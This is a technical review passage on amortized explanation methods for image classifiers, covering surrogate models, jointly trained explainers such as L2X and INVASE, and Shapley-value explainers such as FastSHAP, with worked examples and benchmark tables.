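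Amortization is a further defence against adversarial masks, since an explainer can't tailor a pattern to one picture as easily as a per-input search can. The search follows f's gradient for that picture, which is the information an adversarial pattern requires. It therefore needs a heavy smoothness penalty, which blurs its masks. The explainer's advantage is plausible, but Dabkowski and Gal argue for it from the design and don't count how often adversarial masks occur. Their crop-based score is a partial check, because a crop uses none of the values inside the mask and the box around scattered dots would take in most of the picture.

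Even a smooth mask over a blurred background produces a kind of image that f was not trained on, so these defences do not remove the basic problem.

### A surrogate trained on random masks

A surrogate avoids this problem because masked inputs are what it trains on. For each training example, one flips a coin for every feature to get a random set S of visible features, replaces the others with a mask token, and trains the network q to predict the label from what remains:

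maximise the average of log q(y | x_S) over examples (x, y) and random sets S.

Jethani and colleagues prove that the best possible q returns p(y | x_S), the true probability of the label given only the visible features. The proof starts from the fact that the coin flips don't depend on x or y. The average therefore splits into a separate, ordinary classification problem for every set S. Take one such set and one combination of visible values, and let p_y be the share of label y among all inputs that have these values. The expected loss is then

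−Σ p_y·log q_y = −Σ p_y·log p_y + Σ p_y·log(p_y / q_y), summed over the labels y.

The first sum on the right doesn't involve q, so training can't change it. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between p and q, which is zero if they are equal and positive otherwise. *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (2022) gives the same argument for networks that process images as patches.

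For example, suppose that the only visible patch shows stripes, and that 60% of the pictures with such a patch show tabbies and 40% show tigers. A surrogate that gives "tabby" a probability of 0.6 has an expected loss of 0.67. If it gives 0.9, the loss is 0.98, and the difference of 0.31 is the divergence. Overconfidence raises the expected loss because the stripes are the surrogate's only evidence, and both animals have them.

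### Labels or the classifier's outputs

A surrogate trained on labels estimates what the visible features reveal about the true class, which is a fact about the data. To bring in f, one trains on its outputs instead:

maximise the average of Σ f_c(x)·log q_c(x_S) over inputs x and random sets S, summed over the classes c.

Here f receives the complete picture, which it can handle, and the surrogate is trained to predict f's output from the visible part. By the same argument as before, the optimum is the average of f_c over all complete inputs that agree with the visible features. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) reaches this optimum with squared error instead of the logarithm, and *FastSHAP* (2021) uses such a surrogate as its default scoring model. Training needs no labels. It also needs no gradients from f, so f can be a decision tree or a remote service.

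The two targets differ where f makes mistakes. If f regularly classifies black sheep as cows, a surrogate trained on labels should predict "sheep" for them, while one trained on f's outputs should predict "cow".

But even the surrogate trained on f's outputs can give credit to features that f does not use. With the classifier that detects polar bears by the snow, the surrogate still returns "polar bear" with high probability when the mask shows only the bear, because every such bear in the training data stood in snow and f classified it as a polar bear. An explainer that relies on this surrogate can mark the bear and leave out the snow, which is a serious limitation in a tool meant to reveal such shortcuts. Body mass index got credit in the mortality example for the same reason, although it was not an input to that model.

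### How close a surrogate gets to its optimum

The proof concerns an ideal network. Jethani and colleagues tested a real one on three artificial datasets with 11 features each, few enough to also train a separate model for each of the 2,048 possible feature subsets. They compared the two approaches by the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. On the features selected by four explainers, the single network scored 0.001 to 0.027 lower than the separate models. The explainers' ranking was almost the same under both approaches.

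That is encouraging for 11 features, but a picture has far more subsets than any training run can cover, and coin flips sample them very unevenly. With 256 patches, coin flips show 128 on average and almost always between 100 and 156. A mask that shows 10% of the picture, as a good explanation often does, would practically never come up, so sparse masks can be out of distribution for the surrogate too. *FastSHAP* deals with this by sampling more of the subsets that its surrogate will later score. This doesn't change the optimum as long as every subset can occur and the draws don't depend on x.

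The surrogate also needs to distinguish hidden features from visible ones. *FastSHAP* uses a mask value that can't occur in the data, which Jethani and colleagues also recommend. Zero is a poor choice for handwritten digits because about four fifths of the pixels are black, and hidden pixels would look the same. However, Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability as statistical inference*, found that unusual values can hurt performance. They varied the mask value from −10 to 9 on artificial data whose features mostly lay between −2 and 2. Feature selection and accuracy both got much worse once the value left the range from −1 to 1. They also cite a proof that filling hidden features with a constant makes the ideal function discontinuous, and neural networks approximate such functions poorly. An alternative is to give the network the mask as an additional input, so that the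 fill value doesn't have to show what is missing.

Senetaire and colleagues prefer to fill the gaps with plausible content. They use a generative model to produce several versions of the hidden part, run the classifier on each completed picture, and average the results. If the generative model is good, the classifier never receives an odd-looking input. They tested this on pictures that place a handwritten digit next to an item of clothing, where the label depends only on the digit. At the mask size they considered realistic, about 10% of the pixels, their method marked less of the clothing than constant fillings did, with or without a surrogate. On photographs of smiling faces, it did about as well as a constant filling. They trained the classifier together with the explainer in all these experiments, so the results don't show how well the method would explain a fixed f.

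Starting from the trained classifier f is simpler. *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* fine-tunes f on masked inputs until it handles missing patches. The classifier's developer can also include random masking in the original training, so that the classifier itself estimates p(y | x_S) and no surrogate is needed.

### A predictor trained with the explainer

In joint training, the explainer g and a new predictor q learn together from the explainer's own masks. With θ for the explainer's weights and φ for the predictor's, the objective is to

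maximise the average of log q(y | x, masked by m; φ) − λ·R(m) over θ and φ,

where the explainer draws m at random from a distribution that depends on x, and R(m) penalises masks that show a lot. The predictor trains on exactly the inputs it will have to score, including very sparse ones, and it adapts as the explainer changes. The finished pair is a classifier in its own right that supplies a mask with every answer. According to Senetaire and colleagues, work on text had this form by 2016. It selected words from a document, with one penalty for the number of words and another for breaks between them.

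However, the proof for the surrogate no longer applies, because the choice of S now depends on x. The best predictor returns the probability of the label given both the visible values and the fact that the explainer chose this set. That choice may depend on parts of the input that the mask hides, so it can carry information about the label. Jethani and colleagues showed this for the two best-known joint methods, L2X and INVASE.

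Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, introduced L2X. They ask for the k features that share the most information with f's answer Y. Mutual information, I, measures how much one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another, and here

I(X_S; Y) = average of log p(Y | X_S) + a constant.

The constant is the uncertainty about Y before any feature is visible, so the explainer can't affect it. The distribution p(Y | X_S) is usually impossible to compute, and it is different for each set of k features. Chen and colleagues replace these distributions with a single network q, which receives the input with the hidden features set to zero. Because the divergence between p and q is never negative, the average of log q can't exceed the average of log p. Maximising the average of log q over both networks therefore raises a lower bound on the mutual information, and the bound is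 exact when q equals p.

During training, q learns to match f's output probabilities, so L2X needs no labels. After training, the explainer gives each feature of an input a weight in one pass, and the k features with the largest weights form the explanation. *Explaining by Removing* notes that L2X can be interpreted in terms of information only if q returns p(Y | X_S) and f's outputs are the true class probabilities. Joint training doesn't guarantee the first condition.

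In L2X the user sets k, and it is the same for every input. Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar (2019), in *INVASE*, wanted the number to vary, since one patient's diagnosis may depend on two measurements and another's on six. Their explainer gives each feature i its own probability pᵢ and switches it on or off independently of the others. The aim is to minimise

KL( p(Y | x) ‖ p(Y | x_S) ) + λ·(number of features in S),

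so an additional feature is worth including only if it brings the prediction closer to the full-input prediction by more than λ. Yoon and colleagues estimate the two distributions with two networks, a predictor that receives the selected features and the mask, and a baseline that receives the whole input. Both train on the true labels.

The penalty λ is hard to set. *Toward Causal-Aware RL* (Sun, 2022), which adapts INVASE to choose among a robot's possible actions, notes that a large λ made the original method select no features. Early in training the predictor is still poor, so no feature seems useful enough to justify the penalty. Sun addresses this by raising λ gradually from zero, or by aiming for half of the features at first and lowering that share step by step.

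### Gradients through on-or-off choices

L2X and INVASE are both designed to turn each feature fully on or fully off. A partly transparent mask would be easier to train but would hide little, because if the mask shrinks a value of 5 to 0.05, a network can recover it by multiplying by 100.

Hard on/off choices block ordinary backpropagation, however. Suppose the explainer shows a feature with probability 0.60, and the draw is "on". Raising the probability to 0.61 almost always leaves the draw at "on", so the loss doesn't change and the gradient is zero. If the draw does flip, the loss jumps, and the gradient is undefined at the jump. The average loss over many draws changes smoothly with the probability, but computing it exactly for d features requires evaluating all 2^d masks.

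INVASE uses the score-function estimator, also known as REINFORCE or policy gradient. If π(m) is the probability of drawing mask m and L(m) is its loss, then

gradient of the average loss = average of L(m) · (gradient of log π(m)).

This follows because the gradient of π equals π times the gradient of log π. Only log π needs a gradient, and it is a smooth function of the explainer's weights. The loss only has to be computed, so the mask can be hard and the scoring model can be a black box.

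The estimator is right on average but noisy. For example, suppose a single feature is on with probability p = 0.6, and the loss is 0.2 when it is on and 1.0 when it is off. The average loss is 0.2·p + 1.0·(1 − p), so its true gradient with respect to p is −0.8. The table shows the estimator's value for each draw, with and without subtracting a baseline of 0.5 from the loss.

| | Feature on (60% of draws) | Feature off (40% of draws) | Average |
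|---|---|---|---|
| No baseline | 0.2 / 0.6 = 0.33 | −1.0 / 0.4 = −2.5 | −0.8 |
| Baseline of 0.5 | −0.3 / 0.6 = −0.5 | −0.5 / 0.4 = −1.25 | −0.8 |

Without the baseline, most draws push p in the wrong direction and only their average is correct, whereas with it every draw pushes p the right way. Any baseline that doesn't depend on the mask leaves the average unchanged, and a good one reduces the noise. INVASE's third network provides such a baseline. It predicts the label from the whole input, and training subtracts its loss, so the explainer learns from how much worse the prediction gets when the mask hides features. Some noise remains because all features in a draw share one loss, which doesn't show which of them made the difference. This may be why INVASE optimises poorly on pictures of handwritten digits, a problem reported by Jethani and colleagues, who found that it selects much the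 same pixels for every digit.

L2X gets around the problem by softening the choice during training. To draw one feature at random with probabilities p₁, …, p_d, one can add a random number Gᵢ from a particular distribution (the Gumbel distribution) to each log pᵢ and take the feature with the largest sum. Taking the largest is again a hard choice, so L2X replaces it with

Cᵢ = exp((log pᵢ + Gᵢ)/τ) / Σ exp((log pⱼ + Gⱼ)/τ), summed over all features j.

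The result is a sample from the Concrete distribution. All the randomness is now in Gᵢ, which doesn't depend on the explainer, and the rest of the formula is smooth, so backpropagation works as usual. The temperature τ determines how close each sample comes to picking a single feature. If the sums for three features are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1, a temperature of 1 gives weights of 0.45, 0.37 and 0.18. Chen and colleagues use 0.1, which gives 0.88, 0.12 and 0.0001. To choose up to k features, L2X draws k samples and takes each feature's largest value across them. If two samples pick the same feature, the mask shows fewer than k.

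Chen and colleagues chose this estimator because it tends to be less noisy than the score-function estimator. But it gives the gradient of the softened problem, and in the example above the predictor still receives 12% of a feature that should be hidden. REBAR, which Jethani and colleagues use for their explainer, combines the two estimators. It applies the score-function estimator only to the difference between the results of a hard mask and a closely matched soft mask, and uses ordinary gradients for the soft mask's result.

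### A recent joint model for images

L2X and INVASE mask the input, whereas *AIM* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2025) masks the feature maps inside an image classifier. At several stages of a standard network, a small additional network selects which positions in the feature map to keep and sets the rest to zero, using an on-or-off version of the Gumbel method. The model merges the remaining features, from the deepest stage back to earlier ones, and classifies the result. The whole model trains on class labels alone. For harder datasets, an optional penalty pulls the share of positions kept towards a target, which starts at 100% and falls to 35% or 25%.

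Alshami and colleagues wanted to stop classifiers from relying on backgrounds. They tested their method on Waterbirds, an artificial dataset in which the background predicts the kind of bird during training but not during testing. When the background predicted the bird perfectly in training, a ConvNeXt network was 39.6% accurate on the hardest combination of bird and background. Masks raised this to between 73.6% and 78.1%, depending on the settings.

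It is less clear that the gain comes from looking at the bird. The paper measures attention to the bird by the share of a Grad-CAM map that falls inside the bird's outline. In the version of Waterbirds where the link holds for 95% of the training pictures, one setting raised accuracy on the hardest combination from 81.6% to 90.7% but lowered the share inside the outline from 68.3% to 63.0%, while other settings improved both.

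Alshami and colleagues describe their model as "what you see causes what you get", because features that a mask sets to zero can't reach the final classifier. This is true of positions in the feature map, but not of the pixels underneath. Each position already draws on a wide area of the picture, so information about the pixels under a zeroed position can still reach the classifier through neighbouring positions. The masks and the classifier are also trained together, so the choice of positions can carry information here too.

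### What the masks explain

The scoring model and the target it has to match both affect what a mask explains, and Senetaire and colleagues sort methods by both. If f is fixed and the target is its own output, as in the audio explainer that preserves the classifier's top answer, the masks explain f. If f is fixed and the target is the true label, they argue that the masks explain the combination of explainer and classifier. Dabkowski and Gal train their explainer this way, but it receives the class as an input, so one can still read its mask as f's evidence for that class.

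When an explainer and a new predictor are trained jointly, the masks explain that pair, not the original classifier f. L2X trains the pair to imitate f, but the pair can produce the same outputs through a different computation. INVASE trains on labels, so it has no link to f unless one replaces the labels with f's outputs. Senetaire and colleagues' overview lists INVASE among the methods that imitate a given classifier, but the loss they derive for it uses labels from the data.

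| Scoring model | What the masks explain | Inputs out of distribution | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target classifier, weights fixed | f, most directly if the target is f's own output | Nearly all masked inputs | f responds to the filling or to the mask's edges; the mask acts as an adversarial pattern |
| Surrogate trained on random masks | The data, if it trains on labels; f averaged over likely values of the hidden features, if it trains on f's outputs | None in theory; in practice, masks much sparser than those in training | The surrogate estimates poorly; features that f ignores get credit because they accompany ones it uses |
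| Predictor trained with the explainer | The new pair; f only indirectly, if the pair imitates its outputs | Masks unlike the explainer's own | The choice of features gives away the answer; a large penalty leads to empty masks |

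## What else can an explainer be trained to predict?

Most of the explainers described so far mask an input and learn from a scoring model's output on the masked version. Their masks mark a region but don't show how much each part of it contributed. An explainer can instead learn to predict a number for each feature, such as its Shapley value or the effect of hiding it. It can also learn to imitate maps from other methods or to rank pixels by importance.

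### Shapley values

Let v(S) be the probability of a class when only the features in the set S are visible. This probability usually comes from a surrogate. The Shapley value φᵢ of feature i is the average change in v when that feature is revealed, taken over all orders of revealing the features.

In an invented example, a picture of a cat has three patches, which show the cat's face, its tail and a sofa. The second column of the table gives v(S) for "cat".

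| Visible patches S | v(S) | Rise above v(nothing) | Sum of Shapley values in S | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Face | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Tail | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Sofa | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Face, tail | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 | −0.05 |
| Face, sofa | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Tail, sofa | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| All three | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |

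The face adds 0.60 in the three of the six orders where it comes before the tail and 0.40 in the other three, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.50. The same calculation gives 0.25 for the tail and 0.05 for the sofa. The three values add up to 0.80, the full rise from nothing visible to everything visible. Shapley values always have this property, which is called efficiency.

With 196 patches, a common number for vision networks, there are about 10⁵⁹ subsets, so nobody can compute the values this way. The standard per-input method, KernelSHAP, estimates them from a sample of subsets. It relies on a result from 1988 by Charnes and colleagues, which is also the starting point of *FastSHAP*. They showed that the Shapley values solve a weighted least-squares problem:

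minimise Σ w(S)·[v(S) − v(nothing) − Σ φᵢ]² over the values φ,

subject to the φᵢ of all features adding up to v(everything) − v(nothing).

The outer sum runs over all subsets S except the empty and the full one, and the inner sum over the features in S. If S contains k of the d features, and C(d, k) is the number of subsets of that size, the weight is

w(S) = (d − 1) / [C(d, k)·k·(d − k)].

The Shapley values are the scores whose sums best predict v for partly visible inputs. With three features, all six subsets have the same weight. The mean squared difference in the last column, over these six, is 0.005. It can't reach zero because the face and the tail overlap as evidence. Separately they raise the probability by 0.60 and 0.30, but together by only 0.70. Other scores with the same total give a larger error. For instance, 0.60, 0.20 and 0.00 give 0.010.

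With 196 patches, the weights strongly favour subsets that show very few patches or nearly all of them. If one draws subsets in proportion to their weights, about 17% of the draws show or hide a single patch, and only about 0.2% show exactly half the patches.

### Training on the least-squares problem

FastSHAP trains an explainer to solve this problem for every input at once. For each training step, it draws an input x, a class y and a subset S, with S following the weights above. The loss is

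[v(S) − v(nothing) − Σ φᵢ(x, y; θ)]², summed over the features i in S,

where φᵢ(x, y; θ) is the explainer's output for feature i and θ stands for its weights. In this loss v(S) is just a number, so the gradient passes only through the explainer. Neither the surrogate nor the target classifier f has to be differentiable.

The explainer's outputs don't automatically have the right total. FastSHAP corrects them by spreading the gap evenly over the d features:

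φᵢ ← φᵢ + [v(everything) − v(nothing) − Σ φⱼ]/d, summed over all features j.

Suppose the explainer outputs 0.45, 0.30 and 0.20 for the three patches. The total is 0.95 instead of 0.80, so the correction lowers each score by 0.05, to 0.40, 0.25 and 0.15. The distance to the true values (the square root of the summed squared errors) falls from 0.166 to 0.141. *FastSHAP* includes a proof that the correction never increases this distance. The correction can still make a single score less accurate, as it does here for the face.

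The explainer learns to output Shapley values without being trained on any, because those values minimize its loss. For one input and one class, the average loss over random subsets is the objective of the least-squares problem, whose only solution under the constraint is the Shapley values. The full training loss averages these objectives over all inputs and classes. A sufficiently flexible network can minimize them all, in which case it outputs the Shapley values for each input. A single random subset gives a noisy gradient, but the noise averages out over many steps. Because the network uses the same weights for every input, subsets drawn for one picture of a cat also improve the estimates for similar pictures.

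That argument assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation. In practice the noise matters, and *FastSHAP* reduces it by drawing several subsets of features for each input and pairing each subset with its complement. Applying the correction during training also helps. On census data with 12 features, the average distance to the true values was 0.050 without the correction, 0.041 with it applied only after training, and 0.023 with it applied throughout. For tables this small, running KernelSHAP until it converges gives nearly exact values. On three such datasets, KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 model evaluations per input to match a single pass of the explainer.

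The method also works with other definitions of v. On data from a bank's marketing campaign, the explainer was similarly accurate whether v came from a surrogate, from averaging f over random replacement values, or from replacing missing values with fixed typical ones. The choice of v, not the training procedure, therefore determines what the scores explain.

### Shapley values for images

For images, the explainer is a ResNet-50 whose last layers output a 14×14 grid of scores for each class. FastSHAP doesn't correct the totals of these scores. In the cat example, solving without the constraint on the total gives 0.52, 0.27 and 0.07, so each score is 0.02 too high. The error is the same for every feature because the weights depend only on a subset's size, so an explainer that solved the problem perfectly would still rank the features correctly.

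The next table shows the main comparison. Its metrics resemble insertion and deletion, but they measure how often a separate network, trained on random masks, predicts f's original top answer. "Exclusion" removes the most important regions first (lower is better), and "inclusion" restores them first (higher is better). Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Method | CIFAR-10: exclusion | CIFAR-10: inclusion | Imagenette: exclusion | Imagenette: inclusion |
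|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| KernelSHAP, same surrogate | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| KernelSHAP, hidden parts set to zero | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| CXPlain | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

FastSHAP has the best exclusion scores and is second or close to it on inclusion. But the methods in the first two rows estimate the same Shapley values from the same surrogate, so their scores would be identical if both were exact. At least one must be far from exact, and these scores don't show which. The KernelSHAP maps look noisy, which suggests that they had not converged, but exact values were infeasible to compute for these images.

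*Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* provides a more direct check with ViT Shapley, a method that applies the FastSHAP loss to vision transformers. A transformer can leave out a patch without filling it in, because the other patches can be blocked from attending to it. The explainer is also a transformer, and it worked much better when training started from an existing network than from random weights. Its estimates were about as accurate as KernelSHAP's when KernelSHAP used 120,000 model evaluations for a single image.

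The paper also proves how the loss limits the error. If L is the explainer's loss and L* the loss of the exact Shapley values, then

average distance to the Shapley values ≤ √[2·H·(L − L*)],

where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(d − 1). For three features H is 1.5. The scores 0.60, 0.20 and 0.00 in the cat example have a loss of 0.010, and L* is 0.005, so the bound is √0.015, or 0.12. This is also their actual distance. For 196 patches H is still only about 5.9, so the bound grows slowly with the number of features. Its practical weakness is that L* is unknown unless one has the exact values. A falling loss shows that the estimates are improving, but it doesn't show how far they still have to go.

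The insertion and deletion scores below are for ImageNette (the same dataset, spelled differently) and MURA, a collection of bone and joint X-rays. "Leave-one-out" hides one patch at a time and records the drop in probability.

| Method | ImageNette: insertion | ImageNette: deletion | MURA: insertion | MURA: deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Shapley | 0.985 | 0.691 | 0.971 | 0.307 |
| RISE | 0.977 | 0.860 | 0.957 | 0.573 |
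| Leave-one-out | 0.969 | 0.917 | 0.926 | 0.694 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.914 | 0.937 | 0.899 | 0.681 |
| Random order | 0.951 | 0.951 | 0.849 | 0.847 |

On ImageNette, even a random patch order scores 0.951 on insertion, because the objects are large and a few patches are enough to recognise them. Deletion separates the methods much better, and ViT Shapley clearly leads on it.

This test may favour ViT Shapley, because the network that handles the missing patches also defines v. ViT Shapley also performed best with a separately trained evaluator, but it did worse than several other methods on deletion when a classifier was retrained on pictures without the marked patches. The paper attributes this to the shape and position of the holes, which can show a retrained classifier what was there.

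ViT Shapley can also explain classes to which f assigns a low probability. For these classes, its average insertion score was 0.093, compared with 0.023 for RISE and 0.005 for a random order. Most of the other methods produced nearly the same map for every class. A Shapley explainer learns which patches raise or lower the probability of each class, including the wrong ones, so it is better than Dabkowski and Gal's explainer for finding out why a classifier predicted "cow" for an image of sheep.

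### Learning from noisy labels

FastSHAP needs its own loss. One could also estimate the Shapley values of each training picture and train a network to predict them by ordinary regression, but accurate estimates take a lot of computation. Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Amortization*, show that very inaccurate estimates, which take little computation, can be enough.

This works because squared error has its minimum at the mean. For any prediction,

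average of (prediction − label)² = (prediction − mean label)² + variance of the labels.

The explainer can't influence the variance, so the best prediction is the mean label. If the estimates are unbiased, meaning right on average, the mean label is the true value.

In the cat example, a single random order of the regions is enough to make a label for each region. The order face, tail, sofa gives labels of 0.60, 0.10 and 0.10, respectively. Across all six orders, the tail's labels are 0.10, 0.20, 0.20, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40. A single label can be far off, but their mean is 0.25, the tail's true Shapley value. Predicting 0.25 for the tail gives an average squared loss of 0.0092, compared with 0.0117 for predicting 0.30.

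In the experiments, each training picture has only one noisy label, so the network has to average across similar pictures. If it memorised every label, it would reproduce the noise. Covert and colleagues guard against this by keeping the version of the network that performs best on separate validation pictures.

A network trained on ImageNette, with 196 patches per picture and labels from only 512 KernelSHAP samples each, was about as accurate as KernelSHAP with 20,000 samples. Making the labels took most of the computation, since 50 rounds of training took only about as much as 180 further samples per picture. With equal total computation, the network was more accurate than separate KernelSHAP runs even for only 250 pictures. It performed about as well as FastSHAP, which was slightly better at the largest amount of computation. The main advantage of regression over FastSHAP is therefore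 that it is simpler and works with any unbiased estimator.

Training can average out random noise in the labels, but not bias. If every label is 0.05 too high on average, the best prediction is also 0.05 too high, however many labels there are. A more accurate estimator can therefore produce worse training labels. Suppose estimator A has no bias and a variance of 0.04, while estimator B has a bias of 0.10 and a variance of 0.01. B has the smaller mean squared error, 0.02 against 0.04. But ideal training removes the variance, which leaves a squared error of zero for A and 0.01 for B.

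Of the three Shapley value estimators that Covert and colleagues compared, SGD-Shapley often had the lowest squared error, but it is biased. A network trained on its estimates was less accurate than the estimates themselves. The bias can't fully explain this, because the estimates contain the same bias plus noise, so the network's own fitting errors must have contributed.

Training can also fail when the labels have low bias. Banzhaf values resemble Shapley values but give every subset the same weight, and their overall size varies greatly between pictures. The few pictures with large values dominated the squared error. The network fitted those and predicted almost zero for the rest, so its rankings were worse than those in the noisy labels. Rescaling each label to the same length improved the rankings, although it introduced some bias. Shapley values largely avoid the problem because the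 classifier's output fixes their total.

### Imitating other explanations

Regression works with any explanation that can be computed for the training inputs. *CXPlain* (Schwab and Karlen, 2019) used it before FastSHAP existed. According to *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), the label for each feature is how much adding that feature to the input reduces f's error. Covert and colleagues classify the method as amortized leave-one-out. The labels take little compute because f runs only once on the whole input and once with each feature hidden.

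CXPlain's labels are exact, so the explainer can learn to reproduce their flaws exactly. Suppose f gives "seal" a probability of 0.9 when at least one of two faces is visible, and zero otherwise. Hiding one face changes nothing, so both faces get a label of zero, although their Shapley values are 0.45 each. In the FastSHAP experiments, CXPlain used the same network architecture as FastSHAP but scored worse on all four measures, probably because of this difference in targets.

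Unlike the other explainers, CXPlain can estimate its own uncertainty. This involves training several explainers, each on a random sample of the training inputs drawn with replacement, and measuring how much they disagree about a new input. Schwab and Karlen report that this uncertainty correlates strongly with the errors on held-out data. It could help with the amortization gap, which a single explainer can't detect. But it only covers errors in predicting the labels. In the seal example, every explainer would give both faces zero, so the estimated uncertainty would be low.

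*DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses many teachers to try to get past the limits of a single one. For images, it runs 14 existing methods, including Grad-CAM, KernelSHAP and occlusion, on each training picture. It removes near-duplicate maps so that a group of similar methods doesn't dominate, then scores the remaining maps on ten measures of faithfulness and discards any that fall below a threshold on even one. The explainer learns to match the maps that are left.

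Imitation dominates the first part of training. The weight then shifts gradually to a second objective that needs no teacher, which is to maximise

the correlation, over many sets S, between the sum of the scores in S and the change in f's output when S is hidden.

This is close to the idea behind FastSHAP, where the scores of a group should also predict the group's effect. But a correlation doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, so they don't have to add up to a particular total.

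Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation which maximises this correlation for every collection of sets would be optimal on all ten measures. But the proof assumes that such an explanation exists, and it may not when evidence is redundant. In the example of the two seal faces, hiding nothing, hiding face A and hiding both change the output by 0, 0 and 0.9. The correlation is then perfect only if A has a score of zero and B a positive one. If the second case hides B instead, B must have a score of zero and A a positive one, and no pair of scores satisfies both conditions. This fits the proof by Shanklin and colleagues that measures of faithfulness can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. *Learning for Highly Faithful Explainability*, the version of this work presented at ICLR 2026, describes the objective as free of assumptions about the target model, although the 2025 theorem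 does depend on one.

The objective can still be useful in training even if no explanation is perfect. The table gives results for explainers trained for the same number of rounds to explain DeiT, a vision transformer. OCT is a collection of retinal scans.

| Training objective | OCT: insertion | OCT: deletion | ImageNet: insertion | ImageNet: deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, then correlation | 0.944 | 0.356 | 0.568 | 0.127 |
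| Imitation only | 0.913 | 0.463 | 0.501 | 0.185 |
| Correlation only | 0.763 | 0.830 | 0.552 | 0.380 |

Training an explainer only to imitate a teacher's maps gives reasonable results, and adding the correlation loss improves them. Training on the correlation loss alone mostly fails, which Guo and colleagues attribute to poor convergence early in training. FastSHAP learns without a teacher, so the lack of one can't be a problem in general. The correlation loss may be harder to optimise from a poor starting point.

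Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, DeepFaith had the best or tied-for-best average rank on the ten measures. It didn't rank first on every measure, and for DeiT on ImageNet its average rank was 4.4 out of 15 methods. The same ten measures were used to select its training maps, which gives it an advantage over the methods it learned from. Guo and colleagues didn't compare it with FastSHAP or any other trained explainer, so it is unclear whether running 14 teachers improves the results enough to justify the extra work.

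### Rewards instead of teachers

Pan, Moniz and Chawla (2025), in *Fast Explanations via Policy Gradient-Optimized Explainer*, avoid teachers by using reinforcement learning. Their method, FEX, gives each patch a probability of being visible and draws random masks from these probabilities. The reward for a mask is

f's probability for the class on the masked input, divided by the number of visible patches.

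Training raises the probability of masks with a high reward, using the same score-function estimator as INVASE. A second network predicts the average reward as a baseline, and proximal policy optimization limits how much each update can change the probabilities. The final probabilities are the importance map. As with FastSHAP, training needs only f's outputs, not its gradients.

Taken alone, the objective that Pan and colleagues optimise leads to the single mask with the highest probability per patch, although they present the map as an approximation to an average over all masks, weighted by reward. In the cat example, this average is 0.70 for the face, 0.54 for the tail and 0.40 for the sofa, but the expected reward is highest if the explainer always shows only the face, which gives 1, 0 and 0. That result is closer to a small sufficient region than to a division of credit. Real maps are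 less extreme, presumably because training stops after one pass through the data and other terms in the loss also shape them.

One of these terms is a penalty that Pan and colleagues use to tie the average score in each class's map to the probability f gives that class. Without it, the explainer failed in a familiar way, drawing much the same map for "golden retriever" and "Siamese cat" in a picture that contained both. Adding the penalty separated the two animals and also improved the faithfulness scores.

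The FEX paper compares FEX with FastSHAP on ImageNet by removing patches in order of importance and measuring the accuracy of the classifier f. When the most important patches were removed first, FEX scored 0.322 and FastSHAP 0.459 (lower is better). When the least important were removed first, FEX scored 0.730 and FastSHAP 0.708 (higher is better). But this FEX had trained on 1.3 million pictures and FastSHAP on only 50,000, because training FastSHAP on the full set was too slow. When FEX also trained on 50,000 pictures, it scored 0.357 and 0.689, better than FastSHAP on the first measure and worse on the second. The two explainers also had different architectures.

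FastSHAP trains on v(S) for random subsets S and never receives an estimated Shapley value, so Pan and colleagues are mistaken when they say that it depends on "pseudo-labels" from SHAP and can be no better than those labels. It does inherit the definition of the Shapley value and any errors in the surrogate. The criticism fits CXPlain and the imitation phase of DeepFaith better.

### Learning the ranking itself

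Researchers who care about insertion and deletion scores could train the explainer on them directly. But both scores depend only on how the mask ranks the pixels, which blocks backpropagation just as on-or-off masks do.

*Learn to Rank* gets around this with a soft version of sorting, in a method called Amortized Hybrid Attribution (AHA). Suppose there are N regions with scores a₁ to a_N. AHA sets up N evenly spaced target values, from p₁ = 1 for the first rank down to p_N = 1/N for the last, and computes how well each region fits each rank:

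L_ij = −(aᵢ − pⱼ)².

It adds random Gumbel noise, as L2X does, so that it tries different orders during training. It then divides by a temperature τ and takes the exponential of every entry. Finally, it applies the Sinkhorn algorithm, rescaling the rows and columns in turn, 30 times, until each sums to about 1. Entry (i, j) of the result is the degree to which region i holds rank j. Adding a region's entries for the first k ranks gives its value in a soft mask of the top k regions.

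Suppose three regions have scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, with a temperature of 0.1 and no noise. An ordinary mask of the top two regions would be 1, 1 and 0, while the soft mask is 0.99, 0.60 and 0.41. If the second score rises to 0.7, the ordinary mask stays the same, but the soft mask becomes 0.97, 0.79 and 0.25. This changes the loss, which provides a gradient for training the explainer.

AHA uses the soft masks to remove and restore parts of the picture, runs f on the results, and minimises the deletion score minus the insertion score. The gradient passes through f, so unlike FastSHAP and FEX, AHA needs access to f's internals.

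AHA divides the picture into a grid and ranks the cells by their average score. Sorting the individual pixels of a 224×224 picture would need a table with about 2.5 billion entries, and an explainer that could rank single pixels might learn adversarial patterns. At each training step, AHA chooses a random grid size between 7×7 and 28×28 and shifts the grid by a random amount. Because the grid changes, the explainer can't adapt to fixed cell positions and has to produce a map that gives a good ranking at many scales and positions. It therefore learns detailed maps even though training never ranks anything smaller than a cell. A further penalty discourages isolated peaks.

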